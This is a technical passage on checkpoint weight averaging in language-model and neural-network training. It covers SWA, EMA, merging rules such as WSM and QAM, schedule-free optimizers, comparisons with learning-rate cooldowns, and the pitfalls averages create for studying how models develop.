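Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from one run removes much of the jitter, because the random displacements point in different directions and partly cancel. Unlike a cooldown branch, which also removes jitter, averaging requires no extra training.

### Three kinds of average

The simplest average gives every checkpoint the same weight. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, call it stochastic weight averaging (SWA). Their algorithm has four steps:

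1. Train as usual for all or most of the planned run, for example 75 per cent of it.
2. Continue at a constant high learning rate, or at one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
3. After each pass through the data, or each time the rate reaches its lowest point, add the current weights $w$ to the mean $\bar w$ of the $n$ earlier copies: $\bar w\leftarrow(n\bar w+w)/(n+1)$.
4. If the network uses batch normalization, whose layers store averages of past activations, run the data through the finished mean once to recompute them.

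Keeping a running mean requires storing only one extra copy of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues explain its effect geometrically. In many dimensions, jitter keeps the weights near the surface of a sphere around the minimum, and they almost never reach its centre. If the weights have variance $V$ in each of $d$ directions, their distance from the centre is close to $\sqrt{dV}$. The mean of $n$ independent points on that sphere is much closer to the centre, at a distance of about $\sqrt{dV/n}$.

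A running mean never forgets its oldest members. Latest weight averaging (LAWA), which *Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022) introduces, keeps the $k$ newest checkpoints in a queue and averages only those:

$$\bar\theta_E=\frac1k\sum_{i=E-k+1}^{E}\theta_i$$

Here $E$ counts passes through the data. Averaging more than 16 checkpoints made the results worse. Language models are often trained for only one pass through the data, so the spacing between checkpoints has to be set in steps. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) adapts the method in this way for models of 125 to 770 million parameters, sampling checkpoints many steps apart and choosing the spacing separately from $k$.

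The exponential moving average (EMA) updates at every training step:

$$\bar\theta_t=b\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-b)\,\theta_t$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) with decay $b$, slightly below 1, multiplies the model weights from $a$ steps ago by $(1-b)\,b^a$. The mean age of the averaged weights is $b/(1-b)$ steps, or 999 for $b=0.999$. An EMA that began $N$ steps ago also multiplies its starting point by $b^N$. At $b=0.999$, this coefficient is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (2025) analyses the EMA for linear regression and similarly splits its error into bias from the starting point and variance from gradient noise.

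An EMA includes the weights from every step, but researchers must choose $b$ before training starts. Saved checkpoints cover fewer steps, but researchers can average them in different ways after the run, depending on how many they have stored.

### An average as a reweighted history

All three averages have the same effect as shrinking past updates. In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this fact to design a training schedule, warmup-stable and merge, that merges checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate.

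Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be checkpoints from oldest to newest, and let $g_i$ be the total update between $\theta_{i-1}$ and $\theta_i$, so that $\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-g_i$. Each checkpoint is then the oldest one minus all the updates that came between:

$$\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{j}g_i$$

Now average the checkpoints with weights $c_0,\dots,c_k$ that add up to 1. The update $g_i$ is part of every checkpoint from $\theta_i$ onwards, so it appears in the average with the sum of their weights:

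$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j$$

Averaging five checkpoints with equal weights of 0.2 keeps the updates up to the oldest checkpoint at full size and scales the four updates after it by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These are the proportions of a linear cooldown that starts at the oldest checkpoint.

Inverting the formula gives the checkpoint weights that match a given cooldown. For multipliers $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_k$ between 0 and 1, these weights are $c_k=w_k$ for the newest checkpoint, $c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}$ for those in between and $c_0=1-w_1$ for the oldest. The table applies this to five checkpoints. The last column gives the distance, in checkpoint intervals, from the centre of the average to the newest checkpoint.

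| Rule | Weights, oldest to newest | Multipliers on the four updates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Square-root cooldown | 0.45, 0.19, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.23, 0.11 | 2.7 |
| EMA that halves at each checkpoint | 0.06, 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.9 |

An average has to put almost half its weight on the oldest checkpoint to imitate a square-root cooldown. An EMA corresponds to a cooldown that keeps the learning rate high and drops it at the very end, much like the square and mirror-cosine shapes that left high variance in Dremov and colleagues' experiments. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that EMA merges scored below equal-weight and square-root merges.

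Averages and cooldowns both lag behind a run that stays at the full learning rate. An equal average of the weights from the last 10,000 steps is about 5,000 steps behind, and a linear cooldown over the same steps would move the weights only as far as 5,000 steps at the full rate.

### Old updates and new ones

The identity is exact for any optimizer because it only rearranges sums, but it does not make the average equal to an annealed model. In a real cooldown, every step computes a gradient at the weights reached by the smaller steps. The average uses gradients from the noisy weights of the stable phase and only scales them down afterwards. Tian and colleagues treat the updates as independent and ignore the optimizer's internal state, so they present the match as an approximation.

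This difference does no harm on a fixed quadratic bowl. The table compares averaging the weights over 10,000 steps with lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over the same number of steps, both after a stable phase at $\eta=0.01$. Each entry is the share of the jitter's variance that remains, calculated from the one-weight model with SGD.

| Curvature | Equal average | Linear cooldown |
|---|---|---|
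| $h=1$ | 2% | 9% |
| $h=0.1$ | 18% | 28% |
| $h=0.01$ | 74% | 75% |

Let $a=\eta hD$ for $D$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ along a direction with curvature $h$. Averaging leaves a fraction $\frac2a\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-a}}{a}\right)$ of the noise variance, and the cooldown leaves $\int_0^1e^{-av^2}\,dv$. Averaging removes more noise along the stiffer directions because it uses the whole window, whereas the weights after the cooldown depend mostly on noise from about the last $\sqrt{D/(\eta h)}$ steps, or 1,000 steps for $h=1$.

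If an annealed model is better than the average over the same steps, the cause must therefore lie outside this simple model. One possible cause is that a cooldown can enter sharper regions, and the gradients in an average contain no information from there. Another is that an EMA can converge to the average position of the jittering weights instead of the minimum, as it does in the lopsided valley described by Hu, Chen and colleagues.

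### How much noise an EMA removes

For the one-weight model, Hu, Chen and colleagues also derive the exact share of the variance that an EMA leaves. With $\varphi=1-\eta h$, it is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\frac{1-b}{1+b}\cdot\frac{1+b\varphi}{1-b\varphi}$$

At $b=0.999$ and $\eta=0.01$, the stiff direction of the earlier examples ($h=10$, $\varphi=0.9$) keeps 0.9 per cent of its variance and the flat one ($h=0.01$, $\varphi=0.9999$) keeps 91 per cent. When $\eta h$ is small, the formula simplifies to

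$$\frac{m}{m+\ell}$$

where $m=1/(\eta h)$ is the memory of the direction in steps and $\ell=b/(1-b)$ is the lag of the EMA. An average removes half the variance of a direction when its lag equals that direction's memory, and it does almost nothing for directions with a much longer memory.

How much averaging lowers the loss depends on which directions the noise is in. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions in the example with ten stiff and ninety flat ones. The EMA then lowers the excess loss by only about 19 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.20, because most of it comes from the flat directions. If the noise variance is instead proportional to curvature, the same EMA removes 98 per cent of the excess loss. A large drop in loss after averaging therefore suggests that the excess loss came mainly from stiff directions. The average may still be far from the minimum, because the EMA barely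 reduces the displacement in the flat directions.

The lag matters when the model is still learning. In the sloping valley from the earlier section, the floor falls by 0.000001 per step and the jitter raises the loss by 0.0026. An EMA with $b=0.999$ reduces the jitter's contribution to about 0.00002, but the average trails the run by 1,000 steps, which adds 0.001. The sum of the two contributions is lowest, at about 0.0003, with a lag of about 160 steps, where they are nearly equal. This is one reason averages of too many checkpoints get worse.

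*EMA Without the Lag* (2025) proposes a correction. In the notation of *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025), which uses it against noisy training targets, the corrected weights at step $n$ are

$$\theta_n^{\text{BEMA}}=\theta_n^{\text{EMA}}+\alpha_n(\theta_n-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the initial weights and $\alpha_n$ shrinks as training goes on. If the weights had moved at a constant speed since the start, an $\alpha_n$ equal to the lag divided by $n$ would cancel the lag exactly. The method needs only three sets of weights and adds little noise, since $\alpha_n$ is small. For analysis it is riskier, because a model's current direction of learning may have little to do with its total movement since initialization.

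### Window and spacing

Averaging saved checkpoints requires choosing the length of the window and the spacing between checkpoints within it. The table gives the share of variance that remains at $\eta=0.01$, calculated from the same model.

| Average | Lag in steps | $h=10$ | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 checkpoints, 100 steps apart | 200 | 20% | 86% | 98% |
| 5 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart | 2,000 | 20% | 36% | 86% |
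| 41 checkpoints, 100 steps apart | 2,000 | 2% | 37% | 88% |
| 5 checkpoints, 10,000 steps apart | 20,000 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| EMA of every step, $b=0.999$ | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 91% |

Averaging five checkpoints removes at most 80 per cent of the jitter's variance. Adding more checkpoints within the same window helps only along stiff directions, where the jitter is independent from one checkpoint to the next. Along flatter directions, neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, so only a longer window helps. The window should therefore be several times as long as the jitter stays correlated along the flattest direction that matters to the analysis, provided that the model learns little over that time. No window meets both conditions for the very flattest directions.

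Tian and colleagues tested the spacing between averaged checkpoints on a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for each token. They kept the window at about 80 billion tokens and varied how many checkpoints they averaged within it.

| Checkpoints averaged | Spacing in tokens | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 62.77 |
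| 4 | 20 billion | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5 billion | 63.63 |

Most of the gain came from the second checkpoint, and averaging more than eight brought no further gain. The model of independent jitter predicts these diminishing returns, since each doubling of the number of checkpoints halves the jitter's remaining effect. Tian and colleagues found that window length mattered more than the spacing or number of checkpoints, and that the benefit of longer windows also tapered off.

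### QAM, a rule that allows for recomputed updates

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, start from the weakness of reweighting, that the recorded updates come from the wrong places. They define a reference run that uses the same multipliers but recomputes each update where the smaller steps have led. If $F$ is the map that takes the weights from one checkpoint to the next, the reference moves by

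$$\phi_{i+1}=\phi_i+W_i\,\big(F(\phi_i)-\phi_i\big)$$

where $W_i$ is the multiplier of that interval. Quadratic-Accurate Merging (QAM) chooses checkpoint weights whose average matches the endpoint of this reference exactly when $F$ is a step of gradient descent on any quadratic loss.

In QAM, the weight of checkpoint $j$, counted from the oldest as 0, is the probability of getting $j$ heads in total from tossing one biased coin per interval, where the coin for interval $i$ has chance $W_i$ of heads. A short loop computes these probabilities one coin at a time. For five checkpoints and the linear multipliers 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights are about 0.04, 0.25, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.04, while a plain average gives each checkpoint 0.2. Both averages are centred on the middle checkpoint, but QAM puts more of its weight near it.

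This rule assumes gradient descent without noise, and noise favours the plain average. If the jitter is independent from one checkpoint to the next, equal averaging weights leave 20 per cent of its variance and the QAM weights leave 31 per cent. QAM does better where a wide average blends model weights that are too far apart. With 40 checkpoints and linear multipliers, its averaging weights are about as concentrated as those of an equal average of nine neighbouring checkpoints.

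The test results fit that trade-off. Wang, Kong and colleagues merged stable-phase checkpoints of SmolLM3 (about 100 billion tokens apart) and of the 9-billion-parameter OpenEuroLLM-Prelude (about 40 billion tokens apart). They compared QAM with WSM's weights over three window lengths, three cooldown shapes and six groups of tasks. With the short windows of 5 and 10 checkpoints, QAM scored lower in 21 of 36 comparisons, and the typical gap was about a third of a point. With the longest windows, of 15 and 40 checkpoints, QAM scored higher in 29 of 36. Its lead in mathematics was 9 to 11 points on SmolLM3 and 33 to 36 on Prelude. The Prelude figure is inflated because the WSM merges over that window could no longer generate text properly, a failure that Wang, Kong and colleagues warn against generalizing to all WSM merges.

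They also compared merges with the same centre and spread but different weights. Comparison with the reference does not distinguish these merges to second order, yet their scores on the GSM8K mathematics test differed by up to 15 points. Closeness to the reference is therefore a poor guide to a merge's quality. They did not train an annealed model for comparison either.

Their theory shows that no merging rule can always recover the endpoint of the reference run exactly. They construct two smooth loss functions on which gradient descent leaves identical checkpoints, with identical gradients and loss values at each one. The reference runs on these two losses end at different points, separated by a distance of the order of the step size cubed, so the checkpoints alone cannot determine which endpoint is right. The error may be small, but only further training, such as a cooldown branch, can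 remove it.

### Averages in full training runs

Developers already use checkpoint averages to judge a run in progress. During the stable phase, benchmark scores jump from one checkpoint to the next. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that its team judged the model's quality from weighted averages over a sliding window of recent checkpoints, without any cooldown branches. The base model the team chose for the next stage of training was a merge of checkpoints over 500 billion tokens.

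Puro-2B, a language model of about 2 billion parameters, is a fully documented case. Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens with consumer graphics cards. In the second phase of training, which covers 960 billion tokens, the text that its sources rate highest comes last. A long linear decay of the learning rate undermines this ordering, because the model makes its smallest updates on the best text. Luo and colleagues therefore went back to step 218,000, late in the decay, and continued training with the learning rate fixed at its value there. They averaged six checkpoints from this stretch, spaced about 100 steps apart, with equal weights.

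The reweighting identity shows why averaging keeps more of the late data than the linear decay does. Averaging scales down only the updates in its own window, roughly the last 500 steps, while the linear decay scales down the updates of the whole second phase.

| Weights evaluated | Final weights | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data, linear decay | 55.99 | 55.57 |
| Ordered data, linear decay | 57.17 | 57.18 |
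| Ordered data, rate frozen at step 215,000 | 55.64 | 56.80 |
| Ordered data, rate frozen at step 218,000 | 57.12 | 57.81 |

The scores are means over 15 benchmarks. Averaging did not improve the decayed runs, where little jitter was left, and it helped most on the run whose learning rate was frozen earlier, at a higher value. We would expect this pattern if averaging removes noise. But the best model beat plain decay by only 0.64 points, and Luo and colleagues picked it as the best of the variants they tried. Its learning rate was frozen at about 4 per cent of the rate at the start of the second phase, so the result is weak evidence about averages of weights from a full-rate stable phase.

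### Schedule-free optimizers

In all these methods the run never uses its own average. Schedule-free optimizers feed the average back into training. In the version that Defazio describes, the program keeps track of three sets of weights, $x$, $y$ and $z$. At step $t$, with learning rate $\gamma$, it updates them in this order:

$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,G(y),\qquad x\leftarrow x+c_t\,(z-x),\qquad y\leftarrow\beta x+(1-\beta)z$$

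The sequence $z$ takes the large steps, and $x$ is the running average of $z$. The program computes the gradient at $y$, a mixture of typically nine parts $x$ to one part $z$. $G$ is the step of an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. Setting $c_t=1/t$ gives all steps equal weight in the average. For long runs, Defazio recommends weights that grow in proportion to the step number.

By the reweighting identity, equal weights scale the update at a fraction $s$ of the run by $1-s$, which is a linear decay over the run so far. Growing weights scale it by $1-s^2$, which keeps the imitated rate high for longer. In both cases the imitated cooldown ends at the current step, so $x$ is ready to use whenever training stops. Hu, Chen and colleagues show that, for the quadratic model, the variance and expected loss of $x$ both fall in proportion to $1/t$ even though the learning rate is never lowered.

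Schedule-free averaging depends on computing the gradients close to the average $x$, so that $x$ and $z$ develop together. Averaging over a whole ordinary run is useless, as Defazio notes, because the average includes early weights that belong to a very different model.

A researcher who opens a schedule-free checkpoint needs to know which of the three sequences the file contains:

- **$x$** is the model to evaluate and to release, and its loss is far lower than that of the others.
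- **$y$** is the point at which training computes gradients. It is not the best estimate of the model.
- **$z$** has a much higher loss. It is also no substitute for the unannealed weights of an ordinary run, because no gradient ever comes from it.

If the file holds $y$ and $z$ from the same step and $\beta$ is known, then $x=(y-(1-\beta)z)/\beta$ recovers the average. The value of $\beta$ differs between runs, and Defazio raises it from 0.8 to 0.965 in the longest ones.

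Averaging also shrinks the weights, because the mean of different points on a sphere lies inside it. In Defazio's runs, the norm of the averaged weights fell by roughly a factor of 2 before it stabilized. Normalization layers cancel the change in scale, so the model's outputs hardly change, but measures of curvature do. If a matrix can be rescaled without affecting the output, halving it quadruples the curvature of the loss along its directions. Sharpness, and LLC estimates with strong localization, can therefore differ between $x$ and an annealed model that computes nearly the same function. Scaling such matrices to a common norm before comparing the models avoids this.

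### Making an averaged snapshot for analysis

For a checkpoint at step $t$ of an ordinary run, the calculations above suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose a window centred on $t$.** A running average always lags, but someone who works from saved files can use checkpoints from both sides of $t$, and a steady trend then cancels. For Pythia and step 50,000, five checkpoints from 48,000 to 52,000 would do. SmolLM3's files are 40,000 steps apart, so five of them span 160,000 steps, which is too long for dating most changes.
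2. **Keep the conditions constant.** All the checkpoints should come from one run, with the same data mixture and nearly the same learning rate.
3. **Use equal weights.** Rules such as the square-root weights or QAM aim to reproduce the endpoint of a cooldown, which is a different purpose. With an odd number of evenly spaced checkpoints, equal weights keep the centre at $t$.
4. **Add the weights up in 32-bit precision.** Many released files use 16-bit numbers, which can round a weight by up to 0.4 per cent. Wang, Kong and colleagues accumulated in 32 bits and converted back only at the end, and for analysis there is no need to convert back at all.
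5. **Recompute batch-normalization statistics** if the network has any. Most language models do not.
6. **Compare losses on held-out text.** The average should have a lower loss than its members. If it does not, the window is probably too long, or the model changed abruptly inside it.
7. **Repeat the analysis on a second average** from a neighbouring window that shares no checkpoints with the first. The difference between the two results gives a noise baseline.
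8. **Record the steps, the weights and the spacing** along with every result.

The sixth step also yields an estimate of the excess loss. If the checkpoints' jitter is independent, the mean loss of $k$ checkpoints exceeds the loss of their average by $1-1/k$ times the excess loss. For example, if five checkpoints have a mean loss of 2.450 and their average has a loss of 2.430, the excess loss is about 0.025. At the sampling temperature that Hoogland and colleagues used, $n\beta=21.7$, this excess would lower a weakly localized LLC estimate by about 0.5. The estimate of excess loss leaves out flat directions, in which the checkpoints share most of their displacement.

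Averaging weights differs from running an analysis on each checkpoint and averaging the results. Averaging the results cancels the fluctuations of a measurement but keeps the shift proportional to $\eta$. Averaging the weights of $k$ independent checkpoints reduces that shift to $1/k$ of its size. Running the analysis both ways on the same checkpoints therefore shows how much the shift matters, without further training.

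## Where averaged weights and annealed models differ

An average of unannealed checkpoints can replace a cooldown branch only if the two models are nearly the same. Several groups have compared them, and the results range from the annealed model doing better to the average doing better. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the learning rate of the averaged run, the length of the averaging window, or which annealed model was the baseline.

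### Averages on top of a schedule

Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) ran the broadest test in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*. They trained seven kinds of network from AlgoPerf, an optimizer benchmark, on tasks that include translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. They used NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, with a cosine schedule, and averaged the weights either over the latest few checkpoints or with an EMA. AlgoPerf sets a target score for each task, and the averaged weights reached it in 78 per cent of the steps the raw weights needed. Averaging windows about 1 per cent as long as the run worked best.

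This advantage shrank as the learning rate fell. At the end of training on an ad-click prediction task, the averaged weights had a loss of 0.1235 and the raw weights 0.1237. To see how much the advantage depended on the schedule, Ajroldi and colleagues trained a speech model three times, once without annealing, once with annealing to half the peak rate, and once with annealing to zero. Averaging helped a great deal without annealing, but after annealing to zero, the averaged and raw weights performed almost equally well.

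Averaged weights from a long run also scored close to models trained separately on shorter schedules. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who wants a snapshot of a model in mid-run, because it means that the average behaves much like a model annealed at about that point.

Removing the annealing and relying on averaged weights made the final scores worse on every task except the medical scans, where results varied widely between runs. On two tasks the averaged weights still reached the target, but later than with annealing.

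The learning rate may explain part of this gap. They generally tuned only the averaging and kept the annealed baseline's other settings. Hägele and colleagues found that the best constant rate is about half the best cosine peak, so the constant-rate runs were at a disadvantage if they used the baseline's peak rate.

Hägele and colleagues tried averaging and reported that it improves a constant-rate language model throughout training, without extra training. Later papers cite their work for different conclusions. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, cite it as evidence that averaging can replace a cooldown. Ajroldi and colleagues cite it for the view that a more sophisticated annealing strategy could outperform averaging.

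### Constant-rate averages against real cooldowns

Li and colleagues proposed pre-trained model averaging (PMA), an equal average of late checkpoints, in 2025. They claim that the average can match an annealed model, and so can predict how well a model would perform after annealing without running the cooldown. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* on Villanova 2B, a multilingual language model with about 2 billion parameters. At three points in training, they compared the last raw checkpoint, an equal average of 15 raw checkpoints spaced 4 billion tokens apart, and a model annealed to the same token count. They scored each by its average accuracy over a set of reasoning benchmarks.

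| Tokens seen | Raw checkpoint | Average of raw checkpoints | Annealed model | Average of checkpoints from the cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629 billion | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342 billion | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306 billion | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging recovered all of the cooldown's gain at the first point, about 90 per cent at the second and 70 per cent at the third. The gain from averaging barely changed, while the gain from the cooldown grew from 1.7 to 2.3 points. The cooldown may therefore have been doing more than removing noise late in training. The averaging window, whose length was fixed, may also have become too short.

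Curci and colleagues attribute the small gains in the last column to the similarity of the checkpoints. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints was roughly constant in the stable phase and fell towards zero during the cooldown, and its correlation with the gain from averaging was 0.93. Both quantities follow the learning rate, so the correlation alone doesn't show that distance causes the gain. But the quadratic model also predicts small gains when checkpoints barely jitter, because averaging then has little noise to cancel. They also found that averaging stable-phase weights with cooldown weights can lower the score.

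Their results on Pythia can guide anyone averaging its public checkpoints. At 125 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still about two thirds of its peak, averaging five checkpoints added 0.5 to 0.9 points for the three models they tried (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters). Averaging 15 added at most 0.2. At the end of training, averaging five added between 0 and 0.3 points.

Tian and colleagues make the strongest claim for averaging, since their method merges checkpoints instead of using a cooldown. They took a model that had trained at a constant learning rate on 10.2 trillion tokens and continued training it on higher-quality data for another 400 billion tokens in two branches. One branch used an ordinary cooldown, and the other kept the high rate so that they could average its checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 on their benchmarks, and the annealed model scored 62.67.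 After the same fine-tuning, the averaged model scored 64.07 and the annealed model 62.90.

Yet the average had the higher language-modelling loss, 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better generalization. Based on the reweighting identity, a simpler explanation may be that the averaged model had learned more from the new data. A square-root cooldown over 400 billion tokens moves the weights as far as 133 billion tokens at the full rate, while averaging the last twelve checkpoints, saved 25 billion tokens apart, corresponds to about 262 billion tokens at that rate. The new data emphasized quality, so a model that learned more from it could well do better on benchmarks. Tian and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each kind to report, which favours the method with more variants.

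A second experiment by the same team avoids the change of data. At 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, they started real cooldowns of 100 billion tokens and compared each with an average of four checkpoints from a window of the same length. The scores were close at all five points. This supports the PMA claim that an average can predict the quality of an annealed model, at least as measured by benchmark scores.

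### The best schedule depends on the average

Ajroldi and colleagues used an established schedule and added averaging to it. Ousherovitch and Wang asked whether the schedule should change once the developer intends to average. Their method, terminal shrinkage averaging (TSA), mixes the final weights $\theta_T$ with an equal average $\bar\theta$ of recent checkpoints:

$$\hat\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\bar\theta$$

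Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the raw model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the plain average. The experiments used a language model of 286 million parameters, trained for 3,000 steps, with the cooldown stopped at 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the peak learning rate. The average covered eight checkpoints, 32 steps apart. Each setting had five training runs that differed in the order of the data, and the loss was measured in bits per byte of text.

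Raising the final rate from 5 to 15 per cent made the raw model worse by 0.0038 and the TSA model (with $\alpha=0.55$) better by 0.0008. The differences are small but clear in the paired runs. The best $\alpha$ also rose with the final rate, from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.70. Repeating the experiment with AdamW for all weights gave the same pattern. A higher final rate leaves more noise in the weights, so the model benefits more from averaging.

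A one-step example shows why the best step size depends on the averaging strength $\alpha$. Suppose training takes one noisy step of size $\eta$ and TSA mixes the weights from before and after it. This is equivalent to taking a single step of size $(1-\alpha/2)\,\eta$. If the best step size without averaging is $\eta^*$, the best step size with averaging is $\eta^*/(1-\alpha/2)$, or $2\eta^*$ when $\alpha=1$.

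The plain average was 0.0007 worse than the raw weights at the 5 per cent floor. There was little jitter left to remove, and the averaging window covered 7.5 per cent of the run, so the average lagged behind a model that was still improving. This agrees with Ajroldi and colleagues, who found that a window of about 1 per cent was best.

The benefit of averaging also differed between parts of the network. Averaging only the hidden weight matrices, about 30 per cent of the parameters, gave nearly the whole gain. A later search tried separate mixing weights for different parts, and the best setting left the input embedding unaveraged. Averaging may therefore be of little use to a researcher who studies token embeddings, or even do harm, when it improves the rest of the model.

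### Trends that change direction

Averaging weights can reverse the trends over training that a study of model development looks at. In *Post-Hoc Reversal* (NeurIPS 2024), Ranjan, Garg and colleagues trained image classifiers for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 40 per cent of them wrong. The raw model's test error was lowest around epoch 5 and higher at epoch 50, while the error of the averaged weights fell over the same period.

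The proposed explanation for the difference is that averaging cancels much of what the model memorized from wrong labels, because those memorized answers keep changing, and preserves what it learned from correct ones. From one epoch to the next, the model changed its predictions for mislabelled training pictures about twice as often as for correctly labelled ones.

The ranking of learning-rate schedules can also reverse after post-processing. On a set of satellite images, a constant learning rate gave the worst raw models of the three schedules tested. Averaging the weights, combining several runs and recalibrating the predictions made the constant-rate models the best.

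Someone with only the raw checkpoints from the first experiment would conclude that the classifier learned useful patterns for five epochs and then lost them. The averaged weights suggest that it kept learning useful patterns, though a growing amount of memorized noise obscured them. The raw weights did get worse at the task, but that doesn't show that the model had lost those patterns.

Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. Language models usually see each text once, so they have less opportunity to memorize errors, though Ranjan and colleagues point out that next-token prediction is also noisy. Their average also included every epoch since the start, so it had more members at epoch 50 than at epoch 5. A larger average cancels more jitter, so the averaged curve would improve even if nothing else changed. Averages for a developmental study should therefore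 use the same number of checkpoints at every date. If an ability rises and falls in the raw weights but keeps rising in such averages, noise may have caused the decline.

### Gains that further training undoes

An average of checkpoints can perform better than any of them and still be a poor starting point for further training. In *Linear Weight Interpolation Leads to Transient Performance Gains*, Iyer, Dziugaite and Rolnick (2024) trained copies of a network with different SGD noise and then interpolated between their weights. The interpolated networks performed significantly better than the originals, but with further training they failed to improve or got worse. The researchers found that the gains and losses came almost entirely from the harder training examples.

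The quadratic model predicts at least part of this. Averaging puts the weights near the bottom of the valley, but further training at the old learning rate brings the jitter back. At a rate of 0.01, the jitter regains half its variance in about 4 steps along a stiff direction ($h=10$) and in about 3,500 steps along a flat one ($h=0.01$). The model doesn't explain the stronger claim that the interpolated networks end up in a worse region than the originals.

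Those experiments used separate copies of a network, but two groups ran a related test on checkpoints from a single run. Curci and colleagues started one cooldown from the last raw checkpoint, at 503 billion tokens, and another from an average, with the same data and schedule. The annealed models scored 53.7 and 53.9. Tian and colleagues found that a cooldown from an average did better at first but ended no higher than one from a raw checkpoint. The cooldown removes the same noise as averaging does, so the early advantage disappears.

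The average, like a cooldown branch, is therefore off the path that the optimizer follows.

### Averaging across a sudden change

Averaging works when the weights jitter around a point that moves slowly. If one weight instead jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through the window, its average is 0.5, a value it never had. As the window slides forward, the average climbs gradually, which makes the sudden change look slow.

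The problem is worse for circuits because several parts must work together. Suppose a circuit's strength is the product of two weights that both jump from 0 to 1 at the same step. If a fraction $f$ of the window comes after the jump, each averaged weight is $f$ and the circuit's strength is $f^2$. When half of the checkpoints contain the circuit, the averaged model has it at a quarter of its full strength.

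This also shifts the date at which a circuit seems to form. An averaged two-part circuit reaches half strength when $f$ is about 0.71. With a centred window of 10,000 steps, that is about 2,100 steps after the real jump, and a three-part circuit reaches half strength about 2,900 steps after it. If the window ends at the date in question, as it does for an EMA or a running average, the delay for two parts is about 7,100 steps. Under a centred window, a two-part circuit that disappears seems to fade about 2,100 steps too early.

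Short training stages can disappear entirely when weights are averaged. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads formed during a stage that lasted 2,000 steps, so any 10,000-step average that includes this stage also includes weights from other stages.

Averaging can even remove an ability that every checkpoint has. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the network computes it as $a_1a_2+b_1b_2$, where the two products stand for two attention heads. Before some training step, the first head produces the whole output ($a_1=a_2=1$, $b_1=b_2=0$), and after it the second head does ($a_1=a_2=0$, $b_1=b_2=1$). Every checkpoint outputs 1. Averaging a checkpoint from before the step with one from after it sets all four weights to 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5.

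Both errors disappear if the researcher dates the change on the raw checkpoints and then averages separately before and after it.

### Straight paths and the noise scale

In the example with two heads, the loss rises along the straight line between two good sets of weights. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity for cases where the loss stays low along such a line. The equal average of two checkpoints is the midpoint of the line between them, so it can be good only if the loss is low there.

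Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, measured the loss along the lines between checkpoints saved 500 steps apart in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Between neighbouring raw checkpoints, the loss dipped in the middle, as Wen and colleagues had also found. Between neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints, the loss fell steadily from the older to the newer, because averaging had removed the movement across the valley and left the movement along it.

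They also report that five successive averages lie almost on a straight line, with over 94 per cent of their variance in one direction. They argue that smoothing alone wouldn't produce this, but a calculation suggests it would. Each average covers eight checkpoints and shares seven of them with the next. For a random walk in many dimensions with no preferred direction, five such averages have about 96 per cent of their variance in one direction.

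Their method, which extends the line past the newest average, gives better evidence for a real direction of progress. On the GPT-2 model, this lowered the validation loss further, as one would expect if the average lagged behind the bottom of the valley.

The amount of gradient noise affects whether the midpoint is low. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine the relevant settings for SGD into an effective noise scale,

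$$\tilde S=\frac{\eta}{B\,(1-\mu)}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\mu$ the momentum setting. They trained pairs of image classifiers and averaged the two sets of weights. The gain from averaging first rose with the noise scale, then fell. With a learning rate of 0.2, averaging added a median of 1.2 points of accuracy on the CIFAR-100 pictures, against 0.2 points with a rate of 0.01, although the single models were about equally accurate.

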